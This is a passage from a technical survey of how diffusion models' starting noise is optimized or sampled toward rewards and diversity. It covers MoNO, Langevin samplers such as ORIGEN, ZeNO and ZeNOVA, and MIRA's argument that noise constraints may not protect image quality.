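*Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) restricts the direction of movement as well as the length. Its method, MoNO, is designed to increase variety rather than reward. Fast distilled generators tend to return nearly the same picture for a prompt, whichever noise they start from, so MoNO adjusts each new noise vector to make its picture differ from the earlier ones. Chang and Ye later applied the same kind of update to rewards.

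MoNO first splits the starting noise z⁰ by spatial frequency. A low-pass filter P_L keeps the broad patterns in each channel, and whatever remains is the high-frequency part z_H:

z⁰ = u⁰ + z_H, where u⁰ = P_L z⁰

The search may change the low-frequency part u, but not its length, and it may not change z_H. The permitted noise vectors are

M(z⁰) = {z_H + u : u contains only low frequencies and ‖u‖ = ‖u⁰‖}

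This set is a sphere (a kind of manifold, or smooth surface) within the low-frequency subspace, shifted so that its center is z_H. The two parts of the noise are perpendicular, so the length of z stays constant too.

Shi and colleagues let the search change only frequencies up to 15% of the highest one in the noise, about 3.5% of all frequencies. For noise of Stable Diffusion's size, this leaves 580 of the 16,384 dimensions, so u typically has a length of √580, about 24.

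The algorithm produces the images for a prompt one after another:

1. Draw fresh Gaussian noise and split it into u and z_H.
2. Estimate the finished image with a single network call. Pass the estimate to DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, which returns a list of features for each patch of the picture.
3. Measure how much of each patch's features the earlier images already cover at the same position. The average squared length of this overlap is the loss.
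4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z, keep its low-frequency part, subtract the component along u and reverse the sign. Call the result h.
5. Rotate u toward h by a fixed angle φ, so that u becomes cos(φ) u + ‖u‖ sin(φ) h/‖h‖, and add z_H back.
6. After one or four rounds of steps 2 to 5, generate the image in the usual way and add its features to those of the earlier images.

The first image skips the optimization because there is no earlier image for it to differ from. The angle φ is 30° when there is one round and 20° per round when there are four. Because the angle is fixed, a steeper gradient does not produce a larger step.

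The estimate in step 2 is the picture itself for a one-step generator, but only a rough version of it for FLUX.2 [klein], which takes four steps. When Shi and colleagues ran the full sampler instead, diversity was similar and quality slightly better, but the process took 2.37 times as long.

They tested the method by generating four images for each GenEval prompt. They measured diversity with several metrics, including the Vendi Score, an effective count of distinct images that ranges from 1 to 4 for four images. They measured quality with three metrics, including HPSv2. The next table also shows DivGen, an earlier noise-optimization method that protects quality with rewards and penalties.

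| Generator | Measure | Ordinary noise | DivGen | MoNO, 1 round | MoNO, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein], 4 steps | Vendi Score | 1.73 | 1.81 | 2.17 | 2.59 |
| | HPSv2 | 0.313 | 0.315 | 0.303 | 0.294 |
| SDXL-Turbo, 1 step | Vendi Score | 1.94 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.37 |
| | HPSv2 | 0.297 | 0.294 | 0.299 | 0.297 |
| DMD2, 1 step | Vendi Score | 2.04 | 2.31 | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| | HPSv2 | 0.294 | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.293 |

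Four rounds of MoNO gave the most varied images on all three generators. Shi and colleagues describe the quality as stable, which is true of HPSv2 on the two one-step models. On FLUX.2, where diversity rose most, all three quality measures fell. FLUX.2 showed the same pattern on the longer, more detailed prompts of another benchmark, DPG-Bench, where the Vendi Score rose from 1.59 to 2.15 and HPSv2 fell from 0.293 to 0.280. Every noise-optimization method had at most four rounds, which favors methods that take large steps, and DivGen might have caught up with more rounds.

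To find out which constraint mattered, Shi and colleagues removed each in turn on FLUX.2:

| Constraints | CLIPScore | CLIP-IQA (image quality) | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and frequency | 0.332 | 0.610 | 0.294 |
| Frequency only | 0.329 | 0.605 | 0.290 |
| Length only | 0.301 | 0.490 | 0.255 |

Without the length constraint, some areas of the images became oversaturated, but the scores hardly changed. Without the frequency constraint, the images had severe fine-grained artifacts and distorted shapes. This is the clearest evidence so far that keeping the noise at the right length does little to protect an image when the optimizer takes large steps.

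The size of the effect is less certain. Shi and colleagues say all three versions used the same update magnitude. If they mean the same angle, the length-only version moved z about five times as far, because it rotated the whole vector and not just the low-frequency part. The longer move could have caused some of the damage. They also give no diversity scores for the three versions, so the length-only images may have been more varied as well as worse.

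MoNO still allows smooth patterns. It keeps the total energy of the low frequencies constant, which prevents the buildup that reward ascent tends to cause there, but most of that energy can still collect in a single pattern. Rotating u by 30° directly toward the all-ones vector would raise the mean of the entries to 0.094, which is 12 standard deviations from zero. One round of MoNO can rotate u that far if the gradient points in that direction.

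### Means, scales and mixtures of draws

Another way to limit the search is to write z in terms of other parameters and optimize those. One option gives every entry its own mean and scale:

zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢ εᵢ

Here ε is an ordinary Gaussian draw. The optimizer starts from μᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1, and a KL term penalizes moving far from those values.

InitNO optimizes a mean and a scale with a KL term. The term has the same formula as the KL penalty that Hwang and colleagues analyzed, but InitNO applies it to each entry's own mean and scale and sums the results.

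In this form, μ alone can turn ε into any vector, so z is not Gaussian by construction. Only the KL term limits this, and it is a penalty like the others. Changing μ adds ½‖μ‖² nats to the KL term regardless of direction, so the KL term, unlike the norm penalty, penalizes drift along the sphere.

However, the KL term resists harmless moves as strongly as harmful ones. Changing μ to replace ε with another, equally typical draw would incur a penalty of about 16,400 nats, because the two draws are 181 apart. The term therefore keeps z close to its own starting draw rather than to Gaussian noise in general. It penalizes a smooth pattern no more than an irregular change of the same length, so the pattern can still appear if the reward for it is steep enough.

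A second option mixes n independent Gaussian draws and optimizes only their weights:

z = (w₁ε₁ + … + wₙεₙ)/√(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

If the weights are fixed in advance, z is exactly standard Gaussian, because the variances of the independent terms add up to the sum of the squared weights and dividing by the denominator brings the total variance to 1. The division also avoids the shrinkage that left the plain average of 25 draws with a length of 26.

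The guarantee no longer holds once the optimizer picks the weights to raise a reward, just as the best of a hundred random images is no longer a random image. But with few draws, the mixture can't become very atypical in any direction chosen beforehand. Each draw's coordinate along that direction is standard normal, and the most favorable weights combine n of them into a coordinate of about √n. With 25 draws, the mean of the entries can reach about 0.04, or 5 standard deviations. A mean of 0.1 would take about 164 draws. Once n reaches d, the mixtures fill the whole space and only their length is restricted.

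The length needs little correction when n is small. With 25 draws, it stays between about 123 and 133 for any choice of weights, and rescaling can remove that variation.

The next table compares how far the mean can drift under each approach when d = 16,384. For ordinary noise, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.008.

| Search space | Free dimensions | Largest possible mean of the entries |
|---|---|---|
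| Fixed length | 16,383 | 1.00 |
| MoNO | 579 | 0.19 |
| Mixture of 25 draws | 24 | about 0.04 |
| Separate mean and scale for each entry | 32,768 | no limit, but a rising cost |

A smaller search space also makes it harder to raise the reward. Projecting a typical gradient onto the space spanned by 25 random draws keeps only about 4% of its length. MoNO leaves fewer dimensions free than the sphere does, but those dimensions are broad patterns, which Shi and colleagues consider a more stable way to control an image's structure.

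### Hard constraints compared with penalties

A hard constraint has no weight to balance against the reward, so a reward on a different scale doesn't weaken it, whereas ReNO's penalty becomes relatively weaker whenever the combined reward gets steeper. Other settings still need tuning. When Shi and colleagues varied MoNO's angle, frequency cutoff and number of rounds, stronger optimization made the images more varied but lowered HPSv2. The size of the search and of its steps thus controlled the trade-off that a penalty's weight would otherwise control.

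Large steps are easier to handle on the sphere. Under a norm penalty, a large step moves z off the shell, and later steps bring it back only gradually. With ReNO's penalty weight of 0.01 and learning rate of 5, plain ascent removes about 10% of the excess length per step if clipping does not interfere. The exponential map gives the right length after a rotation of any size, so MoNO can rotate u by 20° or 30° at a time. A large step along the full sphere can still ruin an image, as the artifacts in the length-only test show.

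A hard constraint removes options, so it cannot raise the best attainable reward. A search with a limited budget can still reach a higher reward with the constraint than without it, as ZeNO's did. Gradient-free methods have the most to gain because they estimate a direction in thousands of dimensions from a few random perturbations, which makes most of each estimate error. That error is nearly perpendicular to z, so every step lengthens z. In one such run, Chang and Ye observed that the length of z drifted from its normal value while the images rapidly degraded.

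The benefit was not consistent, however. Chang and Ye compared two gradient-free updates on five rewards and two generators. One update used the exponential map, and the other was free to change the length. The exponential map did better in 6 of the 10 cases. On DMD2, for example, it reduced the average error in the number of objects from 9.8 to 1.4 but lowered the score for legible text from 0.40 to 0.24. The unconstrained update also added random noise at every step, which may have helped it escape poor starting points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length. Their own method, ZeNOVA, combines random motion on the sphere with a length that can vary.

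## Sampling high-reward noise instead of maximizing the reward

Penalties and constraints both correct a search for the noise vector with the highest reward. Another approach alters the Gaussian distribution to make high-reward noise more likely, without excluding other noise, and then draws a vector at random. Ordinary Gaussian noise has a length near √d because it is drawn at random. A random draw from a mildly altered Gaussian has nearly the same length, so its length doesn't need a penalty.

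### The reward-tilted distribution

Write R(z) for the reward r(G(z)), and p₀ for the standard Gaussian density. The reward-tilted distribution multiplies this density by an exponential of the reward:

p*(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(R(z)/λ)

The temperature λ is measured in units of reward. If two noise vectors are equally likely under the Gaussian, and one has a reward higher by λ, it is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other under p*. A high temperature leaves the distribution almost Gaussian, while a low one concentrates it on the noise with the highest rewards.

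Min and colleagues derive p* from a trade-off. They look for the distribution p that maximizes

E_p[R(z)] − λ · KL(p ‖ p₀)

The KL divergence measures how far p is from the Gaussian. If Z is the average of exp(R(z)/λ) over Gaussian noise, the expression equals λ log Z − λ · KL(p ‖ p*). Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero exactly when p = p*, so p* is the best compromise at temperature λ.

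A reward with a constant gradient g shows why sampling from p* differs from maximizing it. In this case, p* is a Gaussian with variance 1 centered at g/λ. Its density peaks at g/λ, the point where gradient ascent with a Gaussian log-density penalty stops. A random draw from p* is g/λ plus an ordinary Gaussian vector, so its length is about

√(d + ‖g‖²/λ²)

If ‖g‖/λ is 10 and d is 16,384, the peak has length 10, while a typical draw has length 128.4. The log-density term is therefore correct for sampling, even though it makes a search for the maximum return noise that is much too short.

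The temperature λ determines how much protection this gives. If the reward can vary by at most B, no kind of noise can be more than exp(B/λ) times as likely under p* as under the Gaussian. For ImageReward, B is about 4. With λ = 1, the factor is at most about 55, so noise with a mean of 0.1, which has a probability of about 10^−37 under the Gaussian, remains practically impossible. With λ = 0.001, the factor could be as large as e^4000, so the bound excludes practically nothing.

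### The Langevin step

Langevin dynamics draws from a distribution by repeatedly following the gradient of its log-density and adding random noise. For p*, that gradient is −z + ∇R(z)/λ. With a step size h and a fresh Gaussian vector ε, the simplest update, known as the Euler scheme, is

z_{k+1} = z_k − h z_k + (h/λ) ∇R(z_k) + √(2h) ε_k

The term −h z_k pulls z toward zero, and the gradient term raises the reward. The pull alone would keep shortening z, but the fresh noise is nearly perpendicular to z, so adding it restores the lost length.

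The pull also removes patterns that the norm penalty barely changes. Suppose every entry of an ordinary draw is 0.1 too high and the reward is flat. With h = 0.1, the shift shrinks by a tenth at each step, and after 25 steps it is 0.007, within the normal variation of the mean. The norm penalty reduced the same shift only to 0.0995. The pull would remove a checkerboard or a smooth ramp just as fast, because it shrinks every pattern equally and the fresh noise is unrelated to all of them. A pattern can persist only while the reward keeps pushing z toward it.

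In continuous time, the dynamics have exactly p* as their long-run distribution. Finite steps introduce an error, which is easiest to see when the reward is flat and the target is the standard Gaussian. The Euler scheme multiplies the variance v of each entry by (1 − h)² and then adds 2h, so the variance settles at

v = 1/(1 − h/2)

With h = 0.1, this is 1.053 rather than 1. For d = 16,384, the typical length becomes 131.3 instead of 128, which is nearly five standard deviations too long.

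This error is avoidable. Without a reward, the dynamics are an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which has an exact update for a step of any size:

z_{k+1} = √(1 − s²) z_k + s ε_k, where s² = 1 − e^(−2h)

The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so the variance stays at 1. For h = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.905 and 0.426, compared with 0.900 and 0.447 in the Euler scheme. The exact step reduces the length of z from 128 to about 116, and adding fresh noise with a length of about 54.5 brings it back to 128.

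### ORIGEN

Min and colleagues built ORIGEN, their method for making objects face a requested direction, on an update of this form:

z_{k+1} = √(1 − γ) z_k + γη ∇R(z_k) + √γ ε_k

Here γ is the step size and η equals 1/(2λ). ORIGEN notes that the update needs only one more line of code than gradient ascent. The plain Euler scheme would multiply z by 1 − γ/2 instead of √(1 − γ). These factors are close for small γ, but only the square root preserves the Gaussian distribution. At ORIGEN's setting of γ = 0.3, the Euler factor would give FLUX noise a length of about 266 instead of 256.

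The gradient term still introduces a smaller error. If the gradient were constant and γ = 0.3, the average of z would settle at about 92% of its correct displacement, slightly closer to ordinary noise than it should be.

Min and colleagues also vary the step size with the reward, multiplying γ by a factor that falls from 4/3 when the reward is very low to 1/3 when it reaches its maximum of zero. Taking smaller steps in high-reward regions keeps the chain there longer, which by itself would overrepresent the best regions by a factor of up to four relative to the worst. They cancel this effect with a correction proportional to the gradient of the logarithm of the step factor. Among successful runs, rescaling reduced the average number of steps needed to reach the required accuracy from 14.2 to 12.8.

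The next table compares ORIGEN with ReNO, both using 50 steps on FLUX-schnell. Accuracy is the share of objects within 22.5° of the requested direction, and VQA Score measures how well the images match the prompt.

| Method | Accuracy, one object | Accuracy, several objects | VQA Score, one object | VQA Score, several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNO | 79.6% | 47.8% | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| ORIGEN, fixed step size | 85.4% | 67.9% | 0.732 | 0.804 |
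| ORIGEN | 87.1% | 69.2% | 0.735 | 0.807 |

Most of the gain came from the sampling rule and little from the variable steps. The VQA Score is more convincing evidence than the accuracy figures because neither method optimized it. OrientAnything produced the accuracy figures and also supplied the reward, so the figures could include errors that the optimization exploited. In a user study that did not include ReNO, 100 people compared images from ORIGEN and two earlier orientation methods, and chose ORIGEN's in 58% of cases.

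ORIGEN damaged the images less than ReNO did, but they still scored lower than images generated without optimization. Min and colleagues also wrote the direction into the prompt ("front", "left", "right" or "back") and let FLUX-schnell generate images from unoptimized noise. Accuracy was only 42.4%, compared with 86.6% for ORIGEN, but the VQA Score was 0.739, compared with 0.720 for ORIGEN, and PickScore was 22.9, compared with 22.0.

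### Rejecting some of the steps

A standard correction for finite steps is the Metropolis-Hastings rule. It treats each new vector z′ as a proposal and accepts it with probability

min{1, p*(z′) q(z | z′) / (p*(z) q(z′ | z))}

Here q(z′ | z) is the probability density of proposing z′ from z. If the program rejects a proposal, it keeps the old vector for another step. This accept-or-reject step removes the discretization error, but it works poorly with Euler proposals in high dimension. Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) note in *Ψ-Sampler* that such a sampler rejects most of its proposals for FLUX's 65,536 noise entries.

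The problem appears even with a flat reward. An Euler step gets the variance of each entry slightly wrong, and the acceptance probability combines these small errors over all the entries. For h = 0.1, the formula gives an average acceptance rate of about 15% for d = 16,384 and 0.4% for d = 65,536. With a million entries, the sampler would almost never accept a step of this size. Smaller steps would raise the rate but slow exploration.

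Yoon and colleagues replace the Euler proposal with a preconditioned Crank-Nicolson Langevin (pCNL) proposal, which mathematicians developed for spaces with infinitely many dimensions. It applies the pull toward zero to the average of the old and new vectors:

z′ = z − h (z + z′)/2 + (h/λ) ∇R(z) + √(2h) ε

Since z′ appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved for it, which takes only simple algebra:

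z′ = a z + √(1 − a²) · [ε + √(h/2) ∇R(z)/λ], where a = (1 − h/2)/(1 + h/2)

With a flat reward, this step has the same form as the exact Ornstein-Uhlenbeck step. It preserves the Gaussian for any step size, and the Metropolis-Hastings rule then accepts every proposal in any number of dimensions. Otherwise, rejections depend only on the reward and its gradient. Proposals can still be rejected if the reward changes sharply, but no longer just because z has many entries.

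The Ψ-Sampler uses this chain to choose starting noise for sequential Monte Carlo, a method that denoises several candidate images, called particles, in parallel. At each step, it weights the particles by their estimated reward, copies the promising ones and drops the others. Earlier versions started from ordinary Gaussian noise. Yoon and colleagues argue that this is inefficient because the term through which the reward steers particles shrinks as denoising finishes. The Ψ-Sampler instead takes its starting particles at regular intervals along the pCNL chain.

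A generator with several steps has not produced the finished image at the start, so the reward is computed on the network's first prediction of it. The chain therefore targets an approximation of p*. Yoon and colleagues expect the approximation to be good for recent distilled models, whose early predictions are clearer. They tested object placement, object counts and aesthetic preference. Starting noise from pCNL gave the highest optimized reward on all three tasks, ahead of noise chosen from many ordinary draws and noise from the two Euler-based samplers, with and without rejection. On held-out rewards, pCNL matched or exceeded the other methods.

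### When the gradient is only an estimate

Gradient-free methods estimate the gradient by perturbing z in N random directions and comparing the rewards:

ĝ = (1/N) Σₙ [R(z + δεₙ) − R̄]/δ · εₙ

Here R̄ is the average reward and δ is the size of the perturbations. Directions that give an above-average reward count positively, and the others count negatively. On average, ĝ points along the true gradient. But if the reward is nearly linear over the distance δ, a single estimate is about √(d/N) times as long as the true gradient. For d = 16,384 and N = 16 perturbations, it is about 32 times as long, and its component along the true gradient is about 3% of its length.

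In a Langevin step, this error adds noise that the pull toward zero was not designed to balance. For example, with a constant gradient and ‖∇R‖/λ = 16, a draw from p* has a typical length of 129, and Euler steps with the exact gradient and h = 0.1 settle at about 132. Estimating the gradient from 16 perturbations per step raises this length to about 177. The extra variance is proportional to 1/(Nλ²), so halving the temperature requires four times as many perturbations for the same accuracy. This explains the drift in length that Chang and Ye observed in their gradient-free run.

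### ZeNO

Kim and colleagues designed ZeNO for this setting. Each iteration takes four steps:

1. Make 16 variants of the current noise with the Gaussian-preserving rule, √(1 − β) z + √β εₙ, where β = 0.01.
2. Generate an image from each variant and compute its reward.
3. Average the vectors εₙ, each weighted by how far its reward lies above or below the mean. Call the result u.
4. Replace z with √(1 − β) z + √β ε + 1.5u, using fresh noise ε, and rescale it to length √d.

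Kim and colleagues derive the update from control theory and prove that, for small β, an ideal version of it is a Langevin step toward a reward-tilted distribution. The practical version estimates the push from a few samples and uses a simpler weighting than the theory. For a smooth reward, the settings above correspond to a temperature of about 0.03. They describe the rescaling, which keeps estimation errors from accumulating in the length, as a practical choice outside the proof.

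In a two-dimensional test, the target distribution had 14%, 67% and 19% of its samples in three clusters. ZeNO produced 14%, 70% and 16%. Gradient updates of matched size produced 41%, 38% and 20%, because they tended to move points to a nearby cluster even when its reward was low. However, estimating a gradient is easy in two dimensions, so the test is weak evidence about estimates in 16,384 dimensions.

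For images, Kim and colleagues gave each method the same number of generator calls, 3,200 per result for ZeNO. The table shows PickScore on three one-step generators.

| Method | DMD2 | SDXL-Turbo | LCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 20.49 | 21.65 | 18.53 |
| Best of many draws | 22.29 | 23.08 | 20.65 |
| ORIGEN | 21.83 | 21.50 | 18.83 |
| Ψ-Sampler's pCNL update | 22.56 | 23.35 | 21.11 |
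| ZeNO | 22.68 | 23.43 | 21.53 |

ZeNO scored highest on each generator, but it beat the best of many ordinary draws by only about 0.4 to 0.9. The best draw is also almost certain to be typical Gaussian noise, since choosing the best of n draws makes any rare kind of noise at most n times as likely as in a single draw.

Kim and colleagues suggest that ORIGEN did badly because gradients through the generator can be unreliable. The temperature may matter as much, since at ORIGEN's original setting of λ = 0.625, raising PickScore by a full point makes a noise sample only about five times as likely. Chang and Ye later measured a score of 24.23 for ORIGEN on SDXL-Turbo, higher than ZeNO's score here, so ORIGEN's settings do affect the result.

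ZeNO also works with rewards that have no gradient. On GenEval's counting prompts, it raised DMD2's score to 0.950, compared with 0.838 for the best of many independent draws. On prompts about the relative position of objects, it reached only 0.760 on DMD2 and 0.680 on SDXL-Turbo, compared with 0.840 and 0.900 for the best draw. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ZeNO's dependence on its starting noise. It explores in small steps from that noise, whereas independent draws can come from anywhere in the noise distribution.

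### ZeNOVA

Chang and Ye's method, ZeNOVA, addresses both problems, unstable length and dependence on the starting point, with three additions to gradient-free Langevin sampling.

**Separate direction and length.** ZeNOVA writes z as ρu, where ρ is its length and u a vector of length 1. The angular update projects the estimated gradient and the fresh noise onto the sphere, then turns u with the exponential map. An estimation error can therefore only turn z toward a random direction, which is as typical as any other. The length has its own Langevin step:

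ρ ← ρ + η_R [(d − 1)/ρ − ρ + (u · ĝ)/λ] + √(2η_R) ξ

Here η_R is the step size and ξ is a single Gaussian number. The first two terms in the brackets are the negative gradient of the norm penalty. The added noise keeps the natural spread of lengths instead of fixing ρ at its most likely value. The error in u · ĝ is far smaller than the error in ĝ as a whole, because it comes from only one of 16,384 directions.

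The published angular formula does not fit the listed step size of 0.1. For d = 16,384, it would turn z by about 57 radians per step, or about nine full circles. The code presumably divides the step size by ρ², which reduces the random turn to about 26°.

**A smoothed reward.** A reward that returns whole numbers is flat almost everywhere, so small perturbations often provide no signal. Chang and Ye replace R with a soft value that depends on a wider neighborhood:

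V_σ(z) = λ log E[exp(R(√(1 − σ²) z + σε)/λ)]

The expectation is over Gaussian noise ε, and σ sets the size of the neighborhood. The perturbed vectors keep only 44% of z at σ = 0.9, so the soft value reflects rewards far from z, but they keep 99.5% at σ = 0.1. Chang and Ye prove that tilting the Gaussian by V_σ gives the same distribution as drawing z from p* and then adding noise as in the expectation. ZeNOVA lowers σ from 0.9 to 0.1 during a run, so the target moves gradually from nearly Gaussian noise toward p*.

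**Occasional jumps.** At each iteration, ZeNOVA also draws four new Gaussian vectors, one after another, and replaces the current z with a new one with probability

min{1, exp((R(z′) − R(z))/λ)}

This is the Metropolis-Hastings rule with ordinary noise as the proposal. An accepted jump can reach a distant high-reward region, and it discards any drift accumulated in z. As the current vector's reward rises, ordinary draws are rarely accepted, so most jumps happen early in a run. Chang and Ye note that jumps alone would do worse than keeping the best of the same number of draws.

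The ablation on SDXL-Turbo removes these parts one by one. The removals appear to be cumulative, because the last row has the same results as plain gradient-free Langevin sampling. OCR is the score for legible text.

| Version | ImageReward | PickScore | OCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ZeNOVA | 1.81 | 23.46 | 0.511 |
| Without jumps | 1.73 | 23.19 | 0.441 |
| Also without the smoothed reward | 1.70 | 23.30 | 0.376 |
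| Also without the spherical update | 1.40 | 22.27 | 0.382 |

The spherical update had the largest effect on the two preference rewards. Removing it lowered ImageReward from 1.70 to 1.40 but barely changed text legibility, which improved mainly with jumps and smoothing. The plain version also uses the Euler scheme, whose length error grows with the step size, so the comparison may slightly exaggerate the benefit of working on the sphere. A version with exact Ornstein-Uhlenbeck steps would separate the two effects.

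A test that varied the number of perturbations supports the estimation-error explanation. Chang and Ye ran 25 iterations with 8 to 64 image evaluations per iteration. Reducing the number from 64 to 8 lowered ZeNOVA's ImageReward by only 0.07. With 8 evaluations, ZeNOVA still beat plain Langevin sampling, exponential-map updates and an evolution strategy that each used 64. The test compared complete methods, so the jumps and the smoothed reward may also have helped.

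Chang and Ye also compared samplers in two dimensions, using a reward with several narrow high-reward bands. They obtained the correct distribution by reweighting a large set of ordinary draws. Samples from gradient ascent gathered in only some of the bands, whether it used a norm penalty, rescaling or the exponential map. Plain Langevin sampling left some points far out along the bands, where Gaussian noise is rare. Samples from ZeNOVA's spherical update looked close to the correct distribution. The test supports the sampling rule, but as with ZeNO's clusters, the estimation is much easier in two dimensions.

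### Low temperatures and short runs

The methods use very different temperatures. ORIGEN's is 0.625, ZeNO's works out to about 0.03, and ZeNOVA uses 0.01 for counting and 0.001 for most other rewards. These are not directly comparable because the rewards have different scales, but 0.001 is low for ImageReward. At that temperature, a reward increase of 0.1 makes noise e^100 times as likely. In the constant-gradient example, shifting the center of the Gaussian by a distance s lowers the objective by λs²/2, so a reward increase of 0.1 would offset a shift of about 14. Even a perfect sampler could therefore return noise that the Gaussian would practically never produce.

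Chang and Ye generated 64 images per prompt at three values of the temperature λ to measure its effect on variety. For every method, lowering λ raised PickScore and made the images more alike. ZeNOVA kept more variety than the other methods at the same reward. Choosing λ is thus similar to choosing a penalty weight, and λ needs adjusting whenever the scale of the reward changes.

At low temperatures, the samplers also behave more like searches. ZeNOVA weights each perturbed vector by exp(R/λ). With λ = 0.001, a vector whose reward is 0.01 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the best vector usually determines the direction almost alone. In a jump, a new draw whose reward is 0.01 lower has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of replacing the current one.

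Langevin dynamics are guaranteed to sample from p* only in the limit of infinitely many steps, while practical runs take between 25 and 200. How much of the starting noise remains after a run depends on the step size. With a flat reward and fixed steps of γ = 0.3, ORIGEN would retain about 0.01% of the starting vector after 50 steps. ZeNO, which takes much smaller steps, would retain 37% after 200.

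Stopping early is fairly safe for the noise. Each run starts from a Gaussian draw, and if the gradient is constant, the mean of the distribution moves from zero toward g/λ without overshooting. The distribution after an unfinished run is therefore closer to the starting Gaussian than p* is, but the reward is lower.

The greater difficulty is reaching separate high-reward regions in the right proportions. To move from one to another, Langevin dynamics may have to cross an area of low reward, and the expected time for this typically grows exponentially with the drop in reward divided by the temperature λ. At a temperature of 0.001, a drop of 0.05 multiplies the expected time by about e^50, which is far too long for any practical run. ORIGEN, at its higher temperature, had a related difficulty making objects face away from the viewer, which Min and colleagues attribute to the rarity of such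 images for the given prompt. They solved this by adding "facing back" to the prompt, which made such images more likely before sampling began.

Selecting the final result by its reward also departs from the theory. Kim and colleagues report the best reward found along ZeNO's path, and ORIGEN's algorithm also appears to return its best-scoring image. The result is then no longer a random draw from p*. If the chain were already sampling from p*, choosing the best of 50 states could make any rare kind of noise at most 50 times as likely. This effect is much smaller than that of a tenfold reduction in temperature.

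All these methods start a new run for every image. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) and *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) instead train networks to turn ordinary noise into approximate draws from p*. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach for rewards with gradients. The search takes place once, during training, so each new image needs only a short correction to its starting noise.

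## Whether constraints on the noise are enough to protect the image

All these remedies constrain the noise and rely on the generator to turn acceptable noise into an acceptable image. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a tiny change in the noise can alter the image drastically. They conclude that a method must constrain the images directly, and they propose a method, also called MIRA, that does so.

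### Small changes in the noise

Their Proposition 1 states that two noise vectors can be close together while the image distributions they lead to are far apart. (Each vector leads to a distribution, not a single image, if the sampler adds fresh random noise later.) The proof uses a one-dimensional chain in which every step multiplies the current value by θ and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ²:

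x_{t−1} = θ x_t + ε_t

After T steps from z, the result has mean θ^T z and variance σ²(θ^{2T} − 1)/(θ² − 1). For two starting values z₁ and z₂, the KL divergence between the results is

KL = (z₁ − z₂)² · θ^{2T}(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ^{2T} − 1))

As the chain gets longer, the factor multiplying (z₁ − z₂)² approaches (θ² − 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 1 and starting noise values 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.015 nats for θ = 2 and 50 nats for θ = 100. Because θ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed distance between the starting noise values guarantees similar results.

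The formula is correct, but a chain with θ above 1 is a poor model of an image generator. Such a chain increases the spread of the values at every step, whereas Stable Diffusion turns noise with variance 1 into encoded images on roughly the same scale. To keep the variance at 1 at every step, θ² + σ² must equal 1. With θ² = 0.9 and 50 steps, the same difference of 0.1 would then give a divergence of only 0.00003 nats, because the noise added at each step removes almost all of the starting value's influence.

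Real generators, however, are not linear, and in places they can be very sensitive to changes in the noise. If the images for a prompt fall into two separate groups, two noise vectors on opposite sides of a boundary produce images from different groups, no matter how close the vectors are. Zhai and colleagues show examples in which tiny changes to the starting noise produced markedly different pictures for the same prompt. Tang and colleagues cite earlier observations that the map from noise to image is smooth, but a smooth map can still be steep. The proposition is therefore plausible for real generators, although the proof doesn't show how often such jumps occur.

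### Closeness and typicality

Zhai and colleagues say earlier work limits the size of the noise updates. This is true of gradient clipping and of InitNO's KL term, which keeps z close to its starting draw. The concern in Proposition 1 is fair for these methods, since a small change to z can still change the image a lot.

It does not apply to the norm penalty or the probability regularizer, because both measure whether z looks like a Gaussian draw, not how far z is from the starting noise. Two independent draws both score well under either penalty, even though they are far apart and usually produce different pictures. A large change in the image is not a failure here, because a second ordinary picture of a black duck is as acceptable as the first.

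A better objection to these penalties is that patterned noise, such as the checkerboard, can pass their tests. Proposition 1 does not address this problem.

### Comparing whole distributions

For distributions of noise, there is a guarantee in the opposite direction. The data-processing inequality states that passing two distributions through the same function can't increase the KL divergence between them. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring and colleagues apply it to a fixed generator G. If q is a distribution of modified noise and p₀ is the standard Gaussian, then

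KL(G(q) ‖ G(p₀)) ≤ KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here G(q) is the distribution of images generated from noise drawn from q. The inequality holds because any test that distinguishes the two sets of images can also distinguish the two sets of noise if we first generate images from the noise. It holds no matter how sensitive the generator is.

A small divergence between the optimized noise distribution and the Gaussian limits how common strange images can become. If the divergence is K nats, a kind of image that ordinarily has probability p has probability at most (K + log 2)/log(1/p) after optimization. With K = 5, a kind of image that ordinarily has probability e^−100 could make up at most about 6% of results.

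This does not contradict Proposition 1, which compares two individual noise vectors. Treated as distributions, the vectors are point masses at different locations, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. The inequality still holds, but it gives no useful limit on the images.

The guarantee is most useful for methods that control the distribution of the noise. Eyring and colleagues show that images generated from the reward-tilted noise distribution follow exactly the reward-tilted image distribution. The reweighting depends on the noise z only through the finished image, so the two divergences are equal in this case, and a constraint on the noise is also a constraint on the images.

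Their hypernetwork adds a learned correction f(z) to each Gaussian draw z, and they approximate the resulting noise divergence by half the average squared length of f(z). An average squared length of 9 would give about 4.5 nats. The approximation requires f(z) to vary slowly with z. If any change in z changes f by at most a fraction L of the change in z, the error is at most d(−log(1 − L) − L), where d is the dimension of the noise. For d = 16,384, this bound is 0.8 nats at L = 0.01 but 88 nats at L = 0.1.

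Penalties on individual vectors do not guarantee this. If gradient ascent moves many starting points to a few reward peaks, their distribution ends up far from Gaussian even when every vector passes the tests. The inequality then allows an equally large change in the images.

### MIRA's penalty

MIRA starts from an objective that penalizes changes in the image distribution. With r as the reward and β as the weight of the penalty, it minimizes

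−r(x₀) + β · KL(p(x₀ | z) ‖ p(x₀ | z₀))

Here x₀ is the finished image and z₀ is the unoptimized starting noise. The reference distribution therefore covers only images generated from z₀, not the full range of images the generator makes for the prompt.

Zhai and colleagues can't compute this divergence for images, so they derive a replacement:

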